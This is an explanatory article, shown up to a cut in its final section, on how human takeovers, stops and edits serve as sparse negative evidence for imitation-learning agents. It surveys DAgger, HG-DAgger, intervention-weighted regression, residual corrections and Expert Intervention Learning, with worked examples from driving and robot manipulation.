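# Human interventions and corrections as sparse negative evidence for agents

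## What makes a human correction negative evidence?

Imitation learning, or learning from demonstrations, trains an agent, such as a robot or a program, on recordings of people doing a task acceptably. The agent fits a rule that reproduces their behaviour. The recordings hardly ever show what those people would have refused to do. A person who supervises the trained agent supplies some of this missing information by occasionally taking the controls, stopping the agent or changing its output. Linguists call this kind of information negative evidence. Johnson (2004), in *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science*, defines it as information about which possible sentences do not belong to the language being learned. For an agent, it is information that something is not allowed.

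The rest of the vocabulary comes from the theory of sequential decisions. A state is a description of the situation at one moment, and an action is what the agent does in it. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, write it as a function from states to probabilities over actions, so an agent with a fixed policy may still act differently on two visits to the same state. A demonstration is a recorded example of a person doing the task acceptably, usually a sequence of states with the person's action in each. The permitted region is the set of states and actions that the supervisor will tolerate. All other states and actions make up the forbidden region, and the boundary separates the two regions. The regions are defined by the supervisor's tolerance because that is all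 a correction reveals.

Suppose an agent is driving a vehicle that drifts sideways as it travels along a straight road. The state is the vehicle's distance from the line it should follow, from 0 to 10 metres, and the actions are to steer back, hold course or steer further out. The forbidden region starts at some distance *b* between 0 and 10 metres and includes every position beyond it. A supervisor rides along with a second set of controls and has some idea, perhaps a vague one, of where *b* lies, but the agent has none.

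### What demonstrations leave open

Suppose the demonstrations come from careful drivers who never stray far from the line. Their recordings show that small offsets are acceptable, but not where offsets become unacceptable. A boundary at 9 metres fits the recordings as well as one just past the widest recorded offset.

The same holds for any task. Let *D* be the set of state-action pairs in the demonstrations and *P* a candidate permitted region. The demonstrations require only that *P* contain *D*. If it does, so does every region that contains *P*, including the one in which nothing is forbidden. Further demonstrations enlarge *D* and eliminate candidates that are too small, but they cannot eliminate a candidate for being too large. A single state-action pair *z* that the agent knows to be forbidden eliminates every candidate containing *z*. Without any such *z*, an agent can still be cautious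 and choose the smallest region that fits, but it then treats as forbidden everything its teachers happened not to do, most of which may be harmless.

Researchers studying child language encountered this problem first. Johnson gives the example of a child who hears only correct English and begins to acquire a larger language, one that contains every English sentence plus verb-first ones such as "Kicked Mary the boy". No English sentence the child hears will be evidence against the larger language.

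E. Mark Gold formalized the distinction in a 1967 paper (abstract in the Language Evolution and Computation Bibliography). A learner with a "text" receives only strings that belong to the language, while a learner with an "informant" receives both strings that belong and strings that don't, each labeled accordingly. He found that a learner with an informant can eventually settle on the right language for any language in the broad class of context-sensitive languages, but that a text is not enough even for the much simpler class of regular languages.

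Johnson stresses that the theorem concerns classes of languages and how their members relate to one another, so it does not make any single language unlearnable, however complex. An infinite class whose languages share no sentences would be trivially learnable from positive examples. The proof requires languages nested one inside another. Candidate permitted regions nest in much the same way, so the comparison with agents is fair, though it is an analogy rather than an application of the theorem.

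Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, counted how many possible forbidden regions remain after demonstrations on a five-by-five grid. An agent crosses the grid by the shortest path it can find while avoiding a U-shaped set of cells. Each of the 25 cells may be safe or unsafe, so there are initially 2^25 possible forbidden regions, about 33.6 million. One demonstration cut the number to 262,144, and four cut it to 256. Those 256 are the 2^8 ways of marking the eight cells that no demonstration had entered as safe or unsafe, and one of them forbids nothing.

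Chou and colleagues then brought the figure down from 256 to three without observing any violations. They assumed that the demonstrator was minimising a known objective, here the length of the path. If the demonstrator passed up a shorter path, something on it must have been forbidden, so the method lists the shorter paths and counts each one as unsafe. This is indirect negative evidence, because the learner infers a prohibition from what people don't do, as a child might conclude that a construction is ungrammatical after never hearing it. Direct negative evidence is somebody's response to the learner's error. It includes an outright correction and, more debatably, a recast, in which an adult repeats the child's sentence in corrected form. Interventions on an agent are direct negative evidence, or at least candidates for it.

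Indirect evidence depends on knowing what the demonstrator was trying to do. For recordings of people driving in a simulator, Chou and colleagues had to relax the assumption that people drove perfectly. They treated any path with a cost below 90 per cent of the driver's own as certainly unsafe, and reduced the probability that a path was unsafe to zero as its cost rose from 90 to 100 per cent. The recovered region had the highest error of all their experiments.

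Later work has kept that requirement but removed some of the others. In *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026) do not need to know the system's physics in advance. They learn a local model of it from the demonstrations, use the model to generate nearby behaviour that would have earned more reward, and train on that behaviour as synthetic examples of violation. The expert must still be at least locally optimal, so if a driver hugs the line out of habit, a method of this kind would infer that the driver is obeying a strict rule.

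The other common aid is to assume the form of the forbidden region beforehand. *Learning Parametric Constraints in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2019) describes the recovery problem as "very ill-posed" unless the learner can use a parameterization, which describes the region with a set of adjustable numbers. The drifting vehicle example makes a strong assumption of this sort, that the single number *b* describes the whole forbidden region, but real tasks are seldom that simple.

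### Takeovers, stops and edits

An intervention is any human act that changes what an agent is doing or has produced. In a takeover, the person acts in the agent's place and later hands control back. A stop halts the agent without showing what it should have done. An edit changes the agent's finished or proposed output, as when someone redraws part of the path a self-driving vehicle plans to take. Interventions can show that something was wrong, when it went wrong, and what to do instead, but few show all three well.

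Among human corrections, a stop conveys the least information. Pronovost and colleagues study emergency stops, where the supervisor gives a yes-or-no signal and the run ends. The signal shows that the behaviour should not continue, but not what should replace it. If the supervisor halts a vehicle that has drifted off course, the agent knows roughly when the error occurred, but not whether it should have steered back earlier, slowed down or taken another road. The survey *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* (2025) separates evaluative feedback, which tells an agent how well it is doing, from corrective feedback, which tells it how to improve. A stop is about the coarsest form of evaluative feedback. The survey notes that an agent given evaluative feedback usually has to find better behaviour largely through its own exploration.

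A takeover also supplies an alternative to the robot's action. In the setup that Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026) describe in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, the person's actions drive the robot throughout the takeover, while the robot's own model keeps computing the action it would have taken. The robot can therefore log the camera images, its state, the overridden action and the replacement at every step. *From Action Labels to Sets* (2025) likewise represents a correction as a pair, the robot's action and the human's. Human-gated DAgger, a method in which the person decides when to take over, trains on the human's actions from such pairs. Some corrections don't specify a full replacement. In the relative corrections that *From Action Labels to Sets* describes, the teacher gives only the direction in which the action should change, for example by nudging a vehicle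 to the left without specifying how far it should go.

An edit also provides an alternative, but it supports a weaker claim. In *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback* (2016), a robot proposes a trajectory and the user returns an improved one. This is evidence that the new trajectory scores higher with that user than the old one did. It doesn't show that the new one is the best available, because the non-expert users in this setting never demonstrate the best. It also doesn't show that the old one was intolerable, since people edit things that were acceptable. An edit also shows where in the output the person made a change, but not when in the agent's work the mistake arose.

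| Intervention | Was something wrong? | When did it go wrong? | What to do instead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover | Usually, or the person expected it to be | Roughly, judging by when the person stepped in | Yes, through the person's own actions |
| Stop | Usually, or the person expected it to be | Roughly, judging by when the person stepped in | No |
| Edit | Perhaps; the new version is at least preferable | No, only where in the output | Yes, through the changed version |

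The timing of a correction can be very informative. Chou and colleagues quantify the difference between learning that a whole path was unsafe and learning which state made it unsafe. If a path runs through *T* different cells and the first and last are safe, learning that the path is unsafe rules out only the candidate regions that mark every cell in between as safe, which is 1 in 2^(*T*−2) of the candidates. For a path of ten cells, that is 1 in 256. If the learner already knows that all the cells but one are safe, the same information shows that the remaining cell is unsafe and can eliminate half of the candidates. In the grid world, the last three candidates survived because the learner lacked this kind of information. They differed over two cells, and no shorter path ran through only one of the two.

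A human intervention may not mean that the agent did something forbidden. In *From Action Labels to Sets*, the teacher may respond whenever the agent's action seems suboptimal, which is a much lower bar. In *Q-OIL* (2026), a study of how robots learn from interventions, eight people supervised a simulated robot on three manipulation tasks. The robot had made less progress just before takeovers than at other times, so people were stepping in when it stalled. This evidence is narrow, but an agent that took each of those takeovers as proof of a prohibition would have learned that hesitation is forbidden.

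People also intervene based on what they expect the agent to do. *MILE* (Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2025) gives the example of a household robot moving quickly towards a jar at the edge of a countertop. A person is more likely to step in if the jar is glass than if it is plastic, because a collision would do more damage. The person is acting on a prediction, and the robot might have swerved in time. A takeover can thus occur while the agent is still inside the permitted region, and its meaning depends on the person's prediction as well as on the rule.

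The action a person demonstrates as a correction can also be wrong. *Q-OIL* compared the human's action with the robot's, using a reference estimate of how well each would serve the task in the long run. The human's action was better in 51.8 to 69.9 per cent of corrections. The lower figure is barely above chance, so the study recommends using corrections as soft guidance. This weakens the case for copying the person's actions more than the case for treating a takeover as a sign that the robot was in trouble, since a person can notice trouble correctly and then handle the controls badly.

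The human gives no reason for any of these kinds of intervention. Guo and colleagues give the example of an operator who takes over on seeing that a peg is about to go into its hole off-centre. The robot's log contains an image showing the misalignment and everything else in view, but nothing in the log marks the misalignment as the cause. On the road, a supervisor who takes over at a certain offset might be reacting to the offset, the speed of the drift or a cyclist ahead.

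### Why the evidence is sparse

Gold's informant eventually labels every string. A supervisor's corrections are far sparser, for several reasons that compound one another.

Interventions are few because they take attention and effort. In Korkmaz and Bıyık's model, the supervisor steps in only when his or her own action looks better than the robot's expected action by enough to justify the effort. In their simulations, they kept the share of interventions below 30 per cent to match realistic conditions, and gave the agent only 15 episodes in the first comparison.

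Interventions also cover only the states that the agent reached, so the agent's own behaviour determines where the supervisor can correct it. A vehicle that never drifts past 3 metres will receive no corrections further out, wherever *b* is, and one that drifts on only one stretch of road will receive them only there.

Corrections also become rarer as the agent improves. Guo and colleagues count a fall in the operator's takeovers as a typical sign that the problem is solved. On a real socket-insertion task, two hours of human data raised their robot's success rate from 10.0 to 53.3 per cent, and a robot that succeeds more often gives its operator fewer reasons to step in. The agent then gets less new information about the boundary, whether or not it has located the boundary well. Interventions can also be rare because the robot isn't getting the help it needs. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026)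 point out in *Physical AI* that fewer interventions may save money, but withholding needed help can undermine safety or leave the task unfinished.

For most of a supervised run, therefore, the supervisor could intervene but does not. Korkmaz and Bıyık argue that an agent should learn from this as well, because a person who chose to leave the robot alone must have found its actions good enough.

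## What does an agent learn by copying the correction?

The most direct way to learn from a takeover is to treat it as another demonstration, adding the person's actions to the training data so that the agent learns to repeat them. Most systems that learn from takeovers do this. The idea came from the problem that small errors in imitation lead to larger ones, not from the problem of missing negative evidence.

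### Compounding errors and DAgger

Behavioural cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, fits a policy that predicts the person's action from the recorded state. This works well if the states the policy meets later resemble the recorded ones. But the policy's own actions determine which states come next. If a cloned policy drives the drifting vehicle and steers slightly wrong, the vehicle ends up further out than any careful driver went. The policy has no example to follow there, so its next error is likely to be worse.

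*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) quantifies how errors compound. Suppose the cloned policy errs with probability *ε* in the states the expert visits, and the task lasts *T* steps. At each step the policy has roughly an *ε* chance of making its first mistake, after which it may be wrong at every remaining step, up to *T* of them. The expected number of mistakes can therefore reach *T*²*ε*. For a task of 100 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, that is 10 mistakes, compared with 0.1 if errors did not compound. Some tasks show this quadratic growth, so no better bound holds in general.

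Their remedy, DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), collects the expert's advice in the states the learner reaches. The learner first clones a set of demonstrations. It then performs the task, and the expert records the action they would have taken in each state it passes through. The program adds these labels to the earlier data, fits a new policy to all of it and starts another round. In early rounds the expert's action may replace the learner's at random, with a probability *β* that shrinks over time, so that a poor first policy does not fill the dataset with states a better one would never visit.

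After enough rounds, the learned policy's total cost exceeds the expert's by at most about *uTε*, where *ε* is now the error rate of the best available policy on the states collected. The factor *u* is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert acts from then on. If the expert can recover in a few steps, *u* is a small constant and the extra cost grows at most in proportion to *T*. If a mistake is irreversible, *u* can be as large as *T*, and DAgger's guarantee is no better than the one for cloning.

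Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a kart-racing game whose track floats in space, so a badly steered kart falls off. Cloning did not improve as a human expert supplied more laps, because the laps were similar and none showed how to recover from a mistake. With DAgger, the policy almost never fell after five rounds of about 1,000 data points each, and never fell after 15 rounds. In a Super Mario game, the cloned policy often got stuck against obstacles. The expert, a planning program, always jumped from some distance away, so its recordings never showed Mario standing right next to an obstacle.

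Compounding error is still the standard motivation for this kind of training, as in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026), but how much it explains is in dispute. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) re-examines how error depends on task length and suggests that DAgger's benefits may come from something else, such as what the policy can represent. Consistent with this, Laskey, Chuck and colleagues (2016) found in *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations* that DAgger clearly beat cloning on 100 random grid worlds when the policy was a simple linear model. The gap nearly disappeared when they used deep decision trees that could represent the expert's behaviour.

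### Why people label badly without control

DAgger needs a label for every state the learner visits, which is easy for an expert program to supply but hard for a person. Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2020) point out in *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation* that a 30-second task with 20 robot commands a second would require 600 labels per attempt. The person also has to choose each action without seeing what it would have led to.

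Laskey and colleagues measured the effect with ten students, who taught a robot arm to push one object clear of a cluster. Each student gave 20 demonstrations with a game controller, then taught the robot in two ways. In one, they gave 40 more demonstrations. In the other, the robot made 40 attempts, and the students later watched the video at half speed and marked the right movement with a mouse. Policies trained with the extra demonstrations succeeded about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent for those trained with labels.

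To find out why, Laskey and colleagues had five of the students drive the arm and then try to reproduce their commands in the labelling interface. The correlation between the original and reproduced commands was 0.60 for rotation and only 0.22 for translation, so people's labels were a poor guide even to what they would do themselves. This mismatch may not account for the whole gap, because the robot's attempts also strayed into states that needed complicated recoveries, and the policies trained on those attempts had larger errors on held-out data. Laskey and colleagues also prove that in some tasks DAgger can settle on an inferior policy even with unlimited data. Their example is a racing car that takes a muddy side road early on and receives good advice about driving on mud.

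Letting the expert's action through at random does not solve the problem. In *HG-DAgger*, Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) argue that a driver whose steering works only some of the time perceives this as lag and starts to overcorrect, and the learner then copies the overcorrections.

### HG-DAgger

Kelly and colleagues therefore let the person decide when to take control, and keep it for as long as he or she likes. They call the states that the expert judges safe the permitted set. It corresponds to the permitted region, except that it contains states alone and not pairs of states and actions. A gating function *g*(*x*) equals 0 when the state *x* is in the permitted set and 1 when it is not. Nobody writes this function down, because the person is the gate. The action that reaches the vehicle is

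*g*(*x*) · π_H(*x*) + (1 − *g*(*x*)) · π_N(*o*)

where π_H is the human's policy, π_N is the novice's and *o* is what the novice observes of the state. The human may see much more than the novice does. In the driving task, the novice received only its position, heading and speed, the distances to the edges of its lane, and the distance to the nearest car ahead in each lane.

The first novice is a policy cloned from ordinary demonstrations. In each round, the novice drives until the expert sees it enter an unsafe region. The expert takes over, steers back to a safe region and returns control. The program records the observations and the expert's actions only during these recoveries, adds them to the dataset, and trains the next novice on everything collected so far. It discards the novice's own driving, both the long stretches the expert accepted and the moments that prompted the takeover.

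In the driving experiment, a vehicle had to weave between stationary cars about 30 metres apart on a two-lane road. Kelly and colleagues trained an initial policy on 10,000 labelled actions, then refined it with cloning, DAgger or HG-DAgger over five rounds of 2,000 labels each. The final HG-DAgger round produced fewer than 2,000 labels because the novice had become good enough to need little help. In simulation, HG-DAgger reduced collisions and road departures faster and more steadily than cloning or DAgger. DAgger became unstable in later rounds as the novice controlled the vehicle more of the time.

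Kelly and colleagues also tested the policies on a real car driving among simulated obstacles. In roughly a kilometre of driving, the cloned policy had one collision and left the road six times. The DAgger policy had one collision and left the road once, and the HG-DAgger policy did neither. They warn that there was too little driving for statistical confidence, and the difference between one event and none is weak evidence.

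### The doubt threshold

HG-DAgger does try to learn where the permitted set ends. The novice is an ensemble, a group of neural networks trained for the same job, and each network proposes its own steering angle and speed. The networks tend to agree where training data are plentiful and diverge elsewhere. Kelly and colleagues compute the variance of each component of the action across the networks and take the length of the vector of variances as the novice's doubt. The program records the doubt at every takeover. The threshold is the mean of the last quarter of these records, and the estimated permitted set is all states where doubt is at or below it. They use only the last quarter because those takeovers interrupted policies that closely resembled the final one.

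To test the threshold, Kelly and colleagues started the trained policy in simulation from states inside and outside the estimated set.

| Start | Collisions per km | Road departures per km | Mean length of a departure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the estimated permitted set | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.6 seconds |
| Outside it | 7.5 | 12.1 | 3.7 seconds |

The collision rate was 12 times higher outside the set, and the departure rate was 20 times higher. Some of that gap may be an artefact of the starting positions, which came from a band 12 metres wide. The road was 6 metres wide, so some of the outside starts were probably already off it.

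In a second test, Kelly and colleagues compared the estimated set with the road layout, checking point by point across 40 random arrangements of obstacles whether low doubt coincided with free road. The learned threshold was close to the best possible value on every measure. Slightly higher thresholds marked dangerous ground as safe, and lower ones marked safe ground as dangerous. This is good evidence that takeovers can calibrate a boundary, at least in a task where the areas the driver tolerates are almost the same as the areas free of obstacles.

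One of the two assumptions behind the threshold is that people step in at states where the networks disagree. Disagreement measures how unfamiliar a state is, and Kelly and colleagues reason that unfamiliar states are often dangerous because experts avoid danger when they demonstrate. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) object in *ThriftyDAgger* that some risky states are familiar. A robot that feeds someone brings a utensil close to the person's mouth in every demonstration, so the networks may well agree there, even though a small error matters a great deal. Their method adds a separate estimate of the robot's chance of failing from the current state.

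The other assumption is that people step in just as the vehicle leaves the permitted set. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not suit tasks in which the expert cannot recognise danger and react quickly, since a delayed takeover records the doubt at the wrong place. Averaging the recorded values also adds some imprecision. Unless the values are all equal, some takeovers happened when doubt was below the mean, so the estimated permitted set includes states in which the driver took control.

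### Takeovers as signs of a bottleneck

Many actions keep a vehicle safe on a road, but only a narrow range of movements gets a pod into the holder of a coffee machine. Mandlekar and colleagues call the parts of a task that require such precision bottlenecks. They observed that people tend to take over when a robot has trouble entering a bottleneck and hand back control once it is through. The timing of a takeover therefore shows where the task is difficult, and the person's actions show how to get past the difficulty.

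Their method, Intervention Weighted Regression, uses the timing to decide how much each sample counts. It stores the human's and the robot's samples in separate datasets and draws half of every training batch from each. If people were in control for a tenth of the time, each human sample counts nine times as much as a robot sample. The policy then learns to reproduce both by ordinary cloning. The robot's samples are meant to keep the new policy close to the old one. Without them, Mandlekar and colleagues argue, retraining can change the robot's behaviour so much that it starts making different mistakes in places where nobody has corrected it.

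They justify the weighting by treating the person as the curator of a dataset. By intervening, the person shapes a distribution *q* of trajectories so as to maximise

E_q[log *R*] − KL(*q* ‖ *p*)

where *R* is the reward a trajectory earns, *p* is the distribution the robot would produce alone, and KL measures how far *q* departs from *p*. The robot then clones *q*. HG-DAgger amounts to assuming that *q* contains only the human's samples, which ignores the second term. Intervention Weighted Regression includes both sets of samples and gives more weight to the human's.

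In a simulated task of threading a rod through a ring, the initial policy succeeded 58.0 per cent of the time. HG-DAgger raised this to 75.3 per cent and Intervention Weighted Regression to 87.3 per cent. Training on full demonstrations with the same number of human samples gave 76.7 per cent, so HG-DAgger's use of takeovers did no better than ordinary recordings. Pooling the human and robot samples without giving each an equal share gave 74.7 per cent. On the coffee task, with three operators, HG-DAgger reached 69.6 per cent and the weighted method 87.5 per cent. When trained on the data that operators had collected for HG-DAgger, the weighted method still reached 87.3 per cent on threading and 85.6 per cent on coffee, so most of its gain came from how it used the takeovers. All these figures are the best result from each training run, so they somewhat overstate every method's performance.

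### Correcting large robot policies

People now correct much larger policies, many of them vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Some teams apply the HG-DAgger recipe to them with few changes. In *DeMaVLA* (2026), an operator watches a garment-folding robot and takes over when it enters an unsafe, unstable or clearly suboptimal state. The model then trains further on the corrections. *Towards High-DoF Dexterous Manipulation through VLA Post-Training* (2026) lets the operator first return the robot to any point in the previous five seconds, so that the correction begins before the error has grown. *SteerUMI* (2026) collects corrections with handheld devices, without running the robot.

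Retraining a large model on a few corrections may not change its behaviour, or may make it lose skills it already had. A common alternative is to leave the model as it is and train a second network to output a residual, a small correction that is added to the model's action. If the base model proposes *a*_b and the person does *a*_h, the second network learns to output *a*_h − *a*_b.

Xu, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Compliant Residual DAgger*, collected such differences without any takeover. The person pushes on a handle attached to the robot's arm while the base policy keeps running, and the push is recorded as the correction. The base policy alone flipped a book upright on a shelf in 40 per cent of attempts and fitted a belt onto two pulleys in 20 per cent. With a residual trained on 50 episodes of corrections, the rates rose to 100 and 70 per cent over 20 attempts each. The same kind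 of residual trained on full takeovers did worse by 45 and 30 percentage points, and its movements were sometimes jerky, which Xu and colleagues attribute to the abrupt switch of control. Retraining the whole base policy changed little, and fine-tuning it on the corrections alone made it worse. The residual also had force readings that the retrained policies lacked, and these accounted for much of its lead over them.

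Papers differ on whether the residual network should receive the base action as an input. Guo and colleagues prove that if it does, learning the residual is equivalent to cloning the person from scratch, because the network can cancel the base action by copying it with the sign reversed and then has to produce the whole movement itself. In their simulated test of placing a thermal pad, the residual raised the success rate from the base model's 57.5 per cent to 95.0 per cent, but feeding in the base action lowered it to 40.0 per cent. On their real socket-insertion task, HG-DAgger reached 20.0 per cent from the same two hours of human effort, less than half the residual's success rate. Xu and colleagues found that including the base action helped on the book task but hurt on the belt task. *When, Where, and What to Correct* (2026) includes it and adds a gate that switches the residual on and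 off. The question remains open because the proof shows that the two learning problems have the same best solutions, but doesn't rule out a small network finding a good one.

Many large policies generate a movement by starting from random numbers and transforming them step by step. *FlowDAgger* (Murray, Chen and colleagues, 2026) works backwards from the person's action to the starting numbers that would have produced it, and trains a small network to choose such numbers in similar situations. The base model never changes. Murray and colleagues compared this with other ways of adapting the same model, using 50 additional episodes for each method. They measured success on 12 simulated tasks, then taught the model to use a hammer and checked how well it still performed five tasks it already knew.

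| Method | Mean success on 12 tasks | Success on five known tasks after hammer training |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 53% | 96% |
| Fine-tuning on full demonstrations | 71% | 2% |
| Takeovers used to adjust a small set of added weights | 68% | 30% |
| Takeovers used to train a residual | 64% | 69% |
| FlowDAgger | 78% | 88% |

Ten episodes with interventions raised a real robot's success rate at packing a toolbox from 13 to 80 per cent. FlowDAgger cannot produce movements far outside the base model's repertoire. Murray and colleagues also note that, like other methods descended from DAgger, it improves behaviour only in regions where people have supplied corrections.

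### What copying leaves out

All of these methods use the recovery as a positive example. If the supervisor of the drifting vehicle takes over at 6 metres and steers back to the line, a policy that copies the correction learns to steer back at 6 metres. It does not learn that holding course at 5 metres was a mistake, even though the supervisor took over because of that kind of behaviour. The policy might drift out to 6 metres, recover and drift out again, matching the supervisor's example every time. One can prove that copying recoveries does not necessarily teach an agent to avoid the states that require them.

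The methods differ in what they do with the rejected behaviour. HG-DAgger discards it. Intervention Weighted Regression trains the policy to copy some of it, because the robot samples in its training data include the moments just before each takeover. Those moments are a small part of the robot's driving, and its samples helped on balance. FlowDAgger avoids the worst of this problem by keeping the robot's own behaviour only from successful attempts. A residual is trained to predict the person's action minus the robot's, which *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (2026) describes as the error between a rejected trajectory and a corrected one. Adding the ideal residual back to the base action gives only the person's action, so the rejected action is just a reference point for the subtraction.

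Xu and colleagues found direct evidence that the moments before a correction differ from the rest of the robot's behaviour. When they trained more heavily on samples around the start of each correction, the robot succeeded less often than when they emphasised only the samples after the start. They explain that the samples just before the start are "mostly negative data". Their method labels every uncorrected moment with a residual of zero, so giving these samples more weight taught the network not to adjust the base policy's actions just when the policy was going wrong.

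One exception to the general pattern is Sirius, a system for robots that keep learning on the job. According to *UniIntervene++* (2026), Sirius treats takeovers both as corrective labels and as evidence of how much people trust the robot, and reweights its data accordingly.

Engineers might be able to get examples of recovery without takeovers. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) shows that, in theory, adding random noise to an expert's actions during demonstrations can supply enough of these examples for near-optimal imitation, without consulting the expert about the learner's own mistakes. But because the noise pushes the vehicle off course at arbitrary moments, the expert's recovery implies no judgement about anything the agent did. A takeover does imply one, though a method that only copies the correction makes little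 or no use of it.

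## How can the moment of a takeover serve as a label?

When a supervisor takes over, the agent has usually just done something wrong or is about to. A learning method can therefore mark as bad the agent's behaviour in the pre-intervention window, the short period before the takeover. The log already records who was in control at each moment, so nobody has to review the recording afterwards.

### Cutting a run into segments

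Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) develop this idea in the most detail in *Expert Intervention Learning*. Their method, EIL, first appeared a year earlier in *Learning from Interventions*. They assume that the supervisor considers some set of state-action pairs good enough. While the agent stays in this permitted region, the supervisor leaves it alone, even if he or she would have acted differently. As soon as the agent leaves the region, the supervisor takes over and brings it back.

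EIL learns a score *Q*(*s*, *a*) for taking action *a* in state *s*. A higher score is worse, so the policy always chooses the action with the lowest score. The score only has to rank actions correctly and fall on the right side of a threshold *B*, which is arbitrary and which Spencer and colleagues set to 0. It does not represent the total reward or cost that will follow an action, as *Q* normally does in reinforcement learning.

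EIL divides a run that ends in a takeover into three segments and constrains the score *Q*(*s*, *a*) differently in each. It labels the early part of the agent's behaviour, which the supervisor watched without stepping in, as good enough and requires *Q*(*s*, *a*) ≤ *B*. It labels the last part before the takeover, a fraction α_L of the agent's run, as bad and requires *Q*(*s*, *a*) > *B*. The third segment consists of the supervisor's own actions. Each of these must score lower than every alternative in the same state, so that the policy would choose it too.

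Suppose the drifting vehicle moves a metre further out each second that the agent holds course. The agent holds course at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 metres. At 6 metres the supervisor takes over, steers back to 3 metres in one movement and returns control. If α_L is 0.4, the last two of the agent's five actions count as bad.

| Offset | In control | Action | Segment | Constraint, with *B* = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
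| 1, 2 and 3 metres | Agent | Hold course | Good enough | *Q*(offset, hold) ≤ 0 |
| 4 and 5 metres | Agent | Hold course | Bad | *Q*(offset, hold) > 0 |
| 6 metres | Supervisor | Steer back | Intervention | *Q*(6, back) below *Q*(6, hold) and *Q*(6, out) |

HG-DAgger would keep only the last row. EIL also learns that holding course at 4 or 5 metres is a mistake, although the supervisor never demonstrated this.

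If the supervisor takes over late, the recovery may begin in the forbidden region. EIL therefore has a second fraction, α_E, that marks the start of the recovery as bad too. In the example, steering back at 6 metres would then need a score above 0 but below the scores of the other two actions there. Both constraints can hold because 6 metres can be a bad place to be even when steering back is the best action there.

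### Turning the constraints into a loss

Simply counting violated constraints gives a training program little to work with, because a small change in the scores usually leaves the count the same. EIL replaces the count with hinge losses. A hinge loss is zero when a constraint holds and grows in proportion to the size of the violation:

- good enough: max(0, *Q*(*s*, *a*) − *B*)
- bad: max(0, *B* − *Q*(*s*, *a*))
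- intervention: the sum of max(0, *Q*(*s*, *a*) − *Q*(*s*, *a*′)) over all other actions *a*′

Spencer and colleagues call the sum of the first two losses the bounds loss. The third is a copying loss with weight λ. A very large λ turns EIL into HG-DAgger.

Suppose the current score for holding course is the offset minus 5, which gives −4, −3, −2, −1 and 0 at the five offsets. The good-enough segment incurs no penalty. At 4 metres the score is −1 but should be above 0, so the penalty is 1. A score of the offset minus 3.5 would satisfy all five constraints and move the point where holding course becomes unacceptable from 5 metres to 3.5.

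At 5 metres the first score is exactly 0, which violates the constraint but incurs no penalty. Because of this flaw in the published formulas, a score function that gives every action exactly *B* has a total loss of zero, although it can't tell good actions from bad ones. The standard remedy is a margin, such as requiring good-enough scores to be at most *B* − 1 and bad ones at least *B* + 1. Even without a margin, training may avoid the useless solution if it starts from other weights, since it stops adjusting the scores once all the constraints hold.

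EIL repeats this in rounds, as DAgger does, labelling each new run and fitting the scores to all the runs so far.

### When stops alone are enough

Spencer and colleagues adapt DAgger's guarantee to this procedure. After *N* rounds, at least one of the policies has an expected loss, in the states that it visits itself, of no more than

ε_N + γ_N

Here ε_N is the average loss of the single score function that does best in hindsight on the data from all the rounds. The average regret, γ_N, is how much worse the learner's successive choices did on average than that function. If the losses are strongly convex, refitting to all the data makes γ_N shrink roughly in proportion to 1/*N*.

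The guarantee applies to the bounds loss on its own, which needs only a yes-or-no signal of whether the agent was still in the permitted region. An agent could therefore learn to stay in that region from emergency stops, without seeing any recoveries. In the example, it would learn that holding course at 4 metres is bad and try another action there in the next round. If it steered further out, it would be stopped again, and steering back would be the only option left.

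This guarantee depends on strong assumptions. The supervisor has to step in exactly when the agent leaves a fixed region, so not stepping in has to mean approval, which is often doubtful with real people. The losses have to be convex in the trained parameters, which is true if the score is a weighted sum of features but not if it is a neural network. Some score function of the chosen form also has to fit the labels, or ε_N will be too large for the guarantee to be useful.

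Even then, the guarantee depends on the accuracy of the labels. If the pre-intervention window is too long, a policy with a low loss has learned to avoid acceptable behaviour. Because there is no margin, a low loss doesn't imply that few constraints are violated. An agent may also be able to stay in the permitted region without doing the task, for example by parking the vehicle on the line.

### Why copying recoveries may never teach avoidance

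The same theorem covers the copying loss alone, but then it guarantees only that the agent will imitate recoveries well. Spencer and colleagues show how weak that guarantee can be with a counterexample. An agent comes to a junction where it can turn left or right. A right turn is fine, but a left turn leads to a second junction that the supervisor already considers unacceptable, so the supervisor takes over there and turns left. There are four possible policies, and each receives a penalty of 1 for every bad state or miscopied action.

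| First junction | Second junction | Bounds loss | Copying loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | 2 | 0 |
| Left | Right | 2 | 1 |
| Right | Left | 0 | 0 |
| Right | Right | 0 | 0 |

The policy in the first row copies the supervisor perfectly but needs rescuing on every run. It has the same copying loss as the two policies that never need rescuing. More data would not separate them, because each new takeover adds another recording of a left turn at the second junction and no information about the first junction.

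The agent might still learn to turn right at the first junction, but not from the takeovers. HG-DAgger's initial demonstrations would probably show that turn. The counterexample is therefore about what takeovers contribute when an agent only copies them, and it doesn't show that HG-DAgger fails in general.

### A small car at a corner

Spencer and colleagues tested EIL on a one-tenth-scale car. At each step the car compared 64 short paths, each about 3 metres or 15 steps long. It drove the first part of the path with the lowest score and then chose again. The score was a weighted sum of a few features, including the distance to the nearest obstacle and the curvature of the path. The researchers labelled the last 15 steps before each takeover as bad, because the car had usually been planning its way into a bad state for about that long before it got there.

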